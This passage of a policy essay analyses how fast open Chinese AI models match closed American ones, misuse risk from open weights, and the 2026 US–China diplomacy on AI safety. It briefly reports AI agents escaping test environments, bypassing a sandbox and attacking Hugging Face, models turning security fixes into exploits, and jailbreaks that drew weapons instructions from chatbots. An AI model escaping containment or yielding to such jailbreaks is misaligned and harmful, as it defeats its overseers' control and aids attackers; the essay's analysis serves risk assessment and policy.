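All these figures start from a Chinese model and look back to the date when an American one was equally good. To judge risk, we should instead start from a dangerous ability in a closed model and ask when an open one will match it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected defenders on 7 April 2026, is the obvious test. In July scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match its general score in late December, almost nine months after its release. The wait was shorter for hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work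 for Anthropic, a competitor, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too could build complete attacks without human help. In October GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index, at 160 to 165.

Three to nine months is therefore a reasonable range for planning, and its upper end matches Ahmed's estimate.

### Misuse and loss of control

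Misuse depends on who can access a dangerous ability. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, strengthen its filters after an attack or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all of these options, as AISI points out, and is left only with refusals that a user can train away.

Chinese models often don't need much retraining. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, using simple techniques that never worked on the guarded versions of Claude. Anthropic gains if customers distrust Z.ai, but the government testers at CAISI found much the same. They reported that GLM-5.2 helped with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

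Better refusals in K3 would have stopped casual users and people going through Moonshot's own service, but few skilled attackers with the weights. Testing for dangerous abilities, removing some of them from the model, and deciding whether to publish it at all come earlier and could have made a large difference. The two governments published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's weights, and Moonshot released the weights anyway.

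Loss of control begins where developers train and run the strongest systems, which is still mostly in American labs. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch's general index in November, with a score of 174. K3 had scored about 156 in July, by scaling01's estimate.

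The danger also starts before a model is released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If the model had tried to copy itself or sabotage its successor, Anthropic would have been the first able to notice, and Moonshot's safeguards would have made no difference.

Chinese labs still contribute to this risk. A lab that is six months behind reaches the same dangerous level six months later, perhaps with less testing and a weaker plan. Competition from China also gives American companies a reason to hurry, and some have weakened their pledges to pause, in part because competitors might not pause. Open weights add many more operators, some of whom will run an agent without logs or supervision. But an agent that its own developer fails to control is a greater danger if it is also the most capable one in the world.

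### A worked example

The misuse risk from a lag can be quantified. Suppose a closed American model becomes able to exploit 100 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer safeguards the model and gives defenders access, and they start fixing the flaws. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out *L* months later.

Let defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, so that 100 × 2^(−L/h) are left when the weights come out. Let the closed model's safeguards keep out a share *s* of the people who would like to misuse it. The open release matters only to them, because the rest already had the ability. Then

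added exposure = 100 × 2^(−L/h) × s

If *L* is six months, *h* is three and *s* is 95%, defenders have halved the list twice by the release, leaving 25 flaws. The release makes those 25 available to 95% of attackers, so the added exposure is about 24. With no lag, it would have been 95.

| Lag (*L*) | Fast fixing, safeguards stop 95% | Slow fixing, safeguards stop 95% | Fast fixing, safeguards stop 50% | Slow fixing, safeguards stop 50% |
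|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48 | 80 | 25 | 42 |
| 6 months | 24 | 67 | 13 | 35 |
| 9 months | 12 | 56 | 6 | 30 |

Fast fixing means defenders halve the list every three months, and slow fixing means they halve it every twelve. The range for *L* comes from measurements, but the 100 flaws, the speed of fixing and the strength of the safeguards are assumptions.

The lag is valuable only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Lengthening it from three months to nine cuts the added exposure by three quarters if they fix them quickly, but by less than a third if they fix them slowly.

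The numbers are lower if the closed model's safeguards leak, but only because half of the attackers could then use all 100 flaws from the first day. The open release adds less damage because attackers have already done more of it with the closed model.

In practice, flaws may be fixed more slowly than either assumption implies. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic lent Mythos Preview to defenders, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic also keeps a public list of the flaws it has itself reported to open-source projects. Security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 entries on this list in early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217, or 0.6%, as fixed after seven months.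 At that rate, about 99 of the 100 flaws would still be open after a nine-month lag.

This is probably far too pessimistic. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the public list leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic had also added nearly 12,000 of the entries since September, which left maintainers little time to deal with them. The most widely used commercial software may be getting fixed quickly while small volunteer projects fall behind, but there is no public figure for the overall rate of fixes.

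A fix also has to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla published for Firefox but had not yet shipped. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed with Chrome. Publishing a fix can therefore make a flaw more dangerous for a while, so in the example, a flaw should count as fixed only when most users have the update.

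scaling01 guesses that more thorough testing by American labs may add about a month to the true gap. If Chinese labs spent an extra month testing before each release, the added exposure would fall by about 21% with fast fixing and 6% with slow fixing. The extra month would help, but the testing would do much more good if it sometimes led a lab to hold back the weights.

The other concerns what would happen if Chinese labs kept their best models closed. The strongest American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's measure, compared with three for K3.1 Pro. With safeguards that stop 95% of attackers, shortening the lag from six months to three raises the exposure from 24 to 48 with fast fixing, or from 67 to 80 with slow fixing. So the Chinese releases would account for half of the added exposure with fast fixing and about a sixth with slow fixing.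 This assumes that the general lag also holds for hacking, and that Amazon would have released Ergo without Chinese competition.

The example doesn't fit biology well, because nobody can immunize people against every pathogen. Defenders could use a lag to improve DNA order screening or stockpile vaccines, but both take years, so *h* is very long and a delay of a few months helps little. A company that finds a dangerous biological ability in its model therefore has a stronger reason never to publish the weights than one that finds a hacking ability.

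### Red lines and relative rankings

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case that the gap matters. It argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, whether or not an American model does it better, because relative rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. K3 partly supports this argument. It did worse than the American models in every hacking test, but it could still break into a weakly defended network, which is a danger to the network's owner even if better models exist.

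But looking only at absolute ability leaves out defence. The same attack does less damage after defenders have spent six months with a stronger model, so the lag matters too. Much of Remler's concern is also about the Chinese state, which he expects to use AI for censorship, surveillance and espionage. Moonshot could adopt Anthropic's safety framework in full and still have to help the security services if they asked. Remler's report is more persuasive on the need for fast outside testing. He wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, and the K3 assessment took a week. A former American official writes in Just Security that CAISI also tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

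People who think the safety gap matters less while Chinese models trail in capability can cite the same tests. K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench, and the closed models keep advancing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index when GLM-5.3 was at 160. On this view, a missing safety framework does limited harm if the best Chinese model can only do what defenders have been preparing for since spring.

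This argument depends on a lead that is shrinking and that defenders may be wasting. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, although it cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made. Defenders outside the rich countries also have less time than the table suggests, because few of them had early access to the American models. A ChinaTalk writer expects China's state-owned companies, whose security is notoriously poor, to be among the first victims if a Chinese lab publishes a model as strong as Mythos.

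### Open weights or safety research

Another view is that publishing a model's weights matters far more than how much safety research went into the model. The evidence mostly supports this for misuse, where closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max are the safer choice. American developers also have to decide whether to publish weights, and an open model from Amazon needs the same tests as one from Moonshot.

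The strongest objection is that open models help defenders. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models of similar ability. At those prices, a defender or an attacker with a small budget could check far more systems.

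Papadatos of SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week but a hospital can't. Open models would help defenders fix flaws faster, but only once attackers had the weights too. A staged release gives defenders the same help earlier. Open weights most benefit organisations that no American company would accept as a trusted partner, and least benefit large companies that already have early access to the best closed models.

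Deciding whether to release weights can't replace safety research, because a developer needs test results to decide well. Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To keep that promise, it has to measure its own model and competing models before each release. The promise is also weak, because a model can trail the best closed models and still give attackers abilities they couldn't get from any other open model.

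Beijing may make part of the decision for the companies. In October it proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that look for software flaws. The effect on open weights will depend on whether officials apply the rules to general-purpose models with these abilities.

### American failures

Many of the most serious risks so far have started in the United States. American labs were the first to build models with Mythos-level hacking ability, and an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July. American models also help Chinese labs catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, for example by training on their answers. scaling01 agrees that some of it does but says nobody knows how much. If the committee is right,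 an American company that releases a more dangerous model also shortens the wait for a Chinese open version, so its caution reduces the risk from both.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes nearly the opposite view of American restraint, arguing that restricting closed models can no longer keep offensive abilities away from attackers because open models are already very useful to them. That goes too far, since Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders at least four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out, and more than 10,000 flaws turned up early in that period. In the example, the closed model's safeguards and the lag each make the other more valuable, so if either country's companies fail, some of the benefit of the other's caution is lost.

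American labs account for clearly more of the loss-of-control risk, but not all of it. The escape of OpenAI's agent became public quickly enough for Chinese regulators and companies to respond the same year. If a similar agent escaped at a lab that publishes little, the company might fix the problem quietly, and other developers would get no warning.

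## The claim that China ignores AI safety

Americans debating their own AI policy often reduce the gap to the claim that China ignores AI safety. The Chinese government entered that debate in September 2026, ten days before Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. It accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of fearmongering after he called for the industry to slow down and for Washington to keep advanced chips from China.

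### Amodei's essay

On 9 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on AI at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) called that week the one when AI safety "hit the big time".

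Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

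His plan has three steps, the last of which involves China. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and would have to work out how to check compliance.

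*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

Amodei's case for export controls does not depend much on whether Chinese labs are careless. His main objection is to authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI, which he repeated in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The export controls he supports would still apply to a Chinese company with a perfect safety record. A reader's view of Chinese labs' safety, including whether they accept Tencent's system card, therefore does not settle whether they should agree with him about chips.

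### Beijing's reply

Several parts of the Chinese state responded on Monday 14 September. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The commerce ministry said the essay was more proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the same day.

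China's foreign ministry alleged fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stoking fear and confrontation would harm global AI governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, made the best point against Amodei. He said Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen America's lead over China in the meantime. Few governments would join an arrangement on those terms. Amodei could answer that the lead gives America time to slow down safely, but this will appeal mostly to Americans.

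The Chinese officials and writers did not deny that AI could escape human control. The Global Times editorial warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". On the same day, the committee that drafts China's AI standards released Framework 3.0, which includes examples of models that deceive their testers and resist shutdown. Officials called an American's warning fearmongering while their colleagues published a similar one. The officials may have objected mainly to who was giving the warning and what he wanted in return.

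The Straits Times reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an essay published on 13 September that American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. According to Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 15 September 2026), Chen worried most about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could damage social stability, then about cyberattacks and stolen data, and did not mention human extinction.

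Chen's order of priorities matches what China's binding rules cover, so it is good evidence of what the security services fear. It is weaker evidence of the whole government's views, because Chen runs an intelligence ministry that handles foreign spies and domestic threats.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In Lima in 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was the only concrete understanding on AI between China and the United States by mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

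| Meeting | What the American side said about AI | What the Chinese side said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed (Trump); humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | The countries should coordinate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control |

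At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that this was the first time the leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI might threaten humanity.

The two governments' September texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's State Council kept writing "AI". Both governments now endorsed the same two commitments, which was progress since May.

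The incident channel could matter most for frontier safety. If a Chinese lab's agent escaped and the company didn't disclose it publicly, American developers might still learn of it through their government. But the sentence announcing the channel doesn't define an incident or require anyone to report one, and the Chinese government can share only what its companies tell it.

The November APEC meeting in Shenzhen produced less. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety. The clearest result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI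 decisions, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent's agreement goes further than the Lima agreement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. He also described it more narrowly, as a rule that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Thorbecke called that the lowest imaginable bar. Neither version affects how a company tests a model or when it publishes its weights.

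The Asia Society briefing, written before both autumn meetings, gives a reason to expect little from such agreements. In both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the officials with the power to regulate them. America's CAISI has expertise but cannot stop a release, and China has no evaluator with clear authority. A 2024 dialogue in Geneva did not continue after the change of American president, partly because diplomats and security generalists had run it. The briefing suggests starting with dangers that both governments already recognise. Biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain those abilities.

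### How Americans use the claim

In the United States, people use China's supposed indifference to support at least three different policies.

Opponents of regulation say that limits on American companies would give the lead to a less careful rival. Trump's version, "whoever wins AI wins", treats second place as a defeat whether or not China is careless. The claim that China ignores safety makes the argument more respectable, because it lets people oppose safety rules in the name of safety. Thorbecke calls it America's favourite "but-China" argument.

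Supporters of export controls use China in a different argument. The more dangerous the country seems, the stronger their case for denying it chips. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for the AI competition in 2028 and argued that democracies had to lead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Others would slow American AI only if China slowed too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. He asks how a small advantage in one model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would count for so little.

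The condition may also be unnecessary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, so it could slow down without losing its main advantage. (Epoch AI's shares since 2022, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, give a ratio of about seven to one.) AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. This prediction depends on Chinese labs relying heavily on American models.

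Anthropic has a financial interest in parts of its proposal. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was leading the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown could preserve that lead, and export controls would hurt Chinese competitors that sell similar services far more cheaply. In Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the same point about competition. Amodei's plan would also cost Anthropic revenue, because it would be waiting while ahead. His motives are probably mixed, but they don't affect whether a swarm of agents is dangerous.

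### The opposite claim in China

Chinese officials say that China leads the world in governing AI, and some foreign scientists agree. In late 2025, Nature ran an opinion article, "China is leading the world in AI governance", which urged other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization that Beijing had proposed.

Disorder in American AI policy makes the Chinese claim more attractive. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, because he had worked for Anthropic. A June executive order asked developers for up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release but did not require it.

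China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, responded to the Nature article by testing the models. Using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, its researchers easily got DeepSeek's R1 to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did the same. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one such prompt. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's rules and promises had evidently not led them to fix an old and well-known weakness.

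China Media Project argues that Beijing sees AI first as a way to raise China's standing. One official commentary on the 2025 safety framework said it would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. But Reuters found another commentary, on the regulator's website, that said the framework's principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. A government can want both international standing and protection from such threats. China Media Project advises expecting "China first, not safety first", and then checking that expectation against what China does.

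Chinese companies make a more modest claim than the state. The industry insiders who objected in The Star to being judged through a Western lens spoke in February 2026, just before a busy month of launches ahead of the Lunar New Year, so they had a commercial interest. Their objection is fair when a foreign index gives credit for signing European documents, but it doesn't excuse the anthrax result, because China's own frameworks list biological misuse as a danger.

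Concordia AI also has an interest, because it gains influence if foreigners see China as a serious partner. China Media Project lists it among the well-connected groups that amplify Beijing's promises, but Concordia has rated several Chinese models poorly, which a mere publicist would not have done. China Media Project works to expose official spin, so it may be quicker than others to find it.

### "China has no AI safety rules"

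The claim that China ignores AI safety has been false since at least 2023, when the country's binding measures on generative AI took effect. China has more national rules for ordinary chatbots than the United States does.

It is true, more narrowly, that as of December 2026 no binding Chinese rule required developers to test a model for weapons assistance or loss-of-control risks before release. The joint guidelines on agents from May 2026 come closest to such a requirement. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but don't require it. Planned legislation on the whole life cycle of AI could change this, but officials have announced only the plan.

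The narrower statement is also true of the American federal government, which relies on voluntary testing, so it does not by itself show that China is uniquely lax.

### "Chinese labs do no frontier-safety work"

The claim that China ignores AI safety has been false for years if "labs" includes universities and state institutes. By early 2024, Chinese researchers were publishing about 15 papers a month on frontier safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had its own framework in July 2025. More recently, Thorbecke reports, a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of losing human control were already present and measurable.

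Americans who say that China ignores AI safety usually mean companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. SemiAnalysis's count of releases suggests that the claim was close to true of these companies' published work until the second half of 2026. It stopped being true between August and December, when Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek tested or limited their models, or wrote down how they would. It may still be true of Baidu and StepFun, which have published little that outsiders can cite.

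Outsiders don't know how much the companies tested privately before then, but some of their models were still poorly guarded and possibly hard to contain. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents had done something worse a month earlier, so the incident shows a problem common to Chinese and American labs more than a specifically Chinese one.

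### "Chinese leaders do not care about loss of control"

Outsiders cannot observe Chinese leaders' private concerns about AI, but the claim that those leaders never mention the risk of losing control of it has been wrong since 2024 at the latest. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control. In September 2024, its official framework described AI competing with humans for control. Xi himself raised the subject in July 2026 and said again in September that AI must stay under human control.

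How much China's leaders care about AI safety is unknown. "Human control" could mean that operators must be able to stop a rogue AI agent, that a soldier must approve a strike, or that the Party must be able to direct the people who run the AI. Thorbecke thinks the Party's obsession with control gives it little reason to let autonomous machines act unchecked, which is plausible. But so far that obsession has led to strict rules on what chatbots say and almost none on what models can do.

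Smith wants Americans to make China "properly scared" of AI. The public record suggests that at least some Chinese officials already are, and that fear alone hasn't led the government to act. The same could be said of the US government, where a president dismissed similar warnings from his own country's researchers.

### "China would never slow down"

The claim that China would refuse a joint slowdown is a prediction, and the available evidence can't confirm it. There is no public sign that any government has offered China such a deal, so Beijing has apparently had none to refuse. Trump has opposed slowing down at all.

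The evidence suggests that China won't volunteer to slow AI development. In late 2025, China Media Project reported that the government wanted AI to reach 70% of the economy and society within two years, and Framework 3.0 calls innovation the first priority. Chinese officials have considered limits on the export or public release of the most capable models, but those would restrict who can use a model more than how fast companies build the next one. Some Chinese scientists have asked their government to act first on safety, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that self-improving AI will need international cooperation. None of them decides national policy.

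*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) makes the more useful prediction that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The response to Amodei supports this prediction, because Global Times attacked his plan on the grounds that it would preserve American dominance. Salib wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to win a mutual deal. China's objection to second place is also a problem for Parrack's argument. The United States would give up little by slowing down because it has a large lead in computing power, but a joint freeze that preserved such a lead would be a bad deal for China.

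American companies can still slow down alone to some extent, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they delayed some training without waiting for Beijing. Those short delays show only that a company can take a small pause while China continues. Whether China would join a longer pause depends on the terms, and no public account of the Shenzhen summit mentions any terms.
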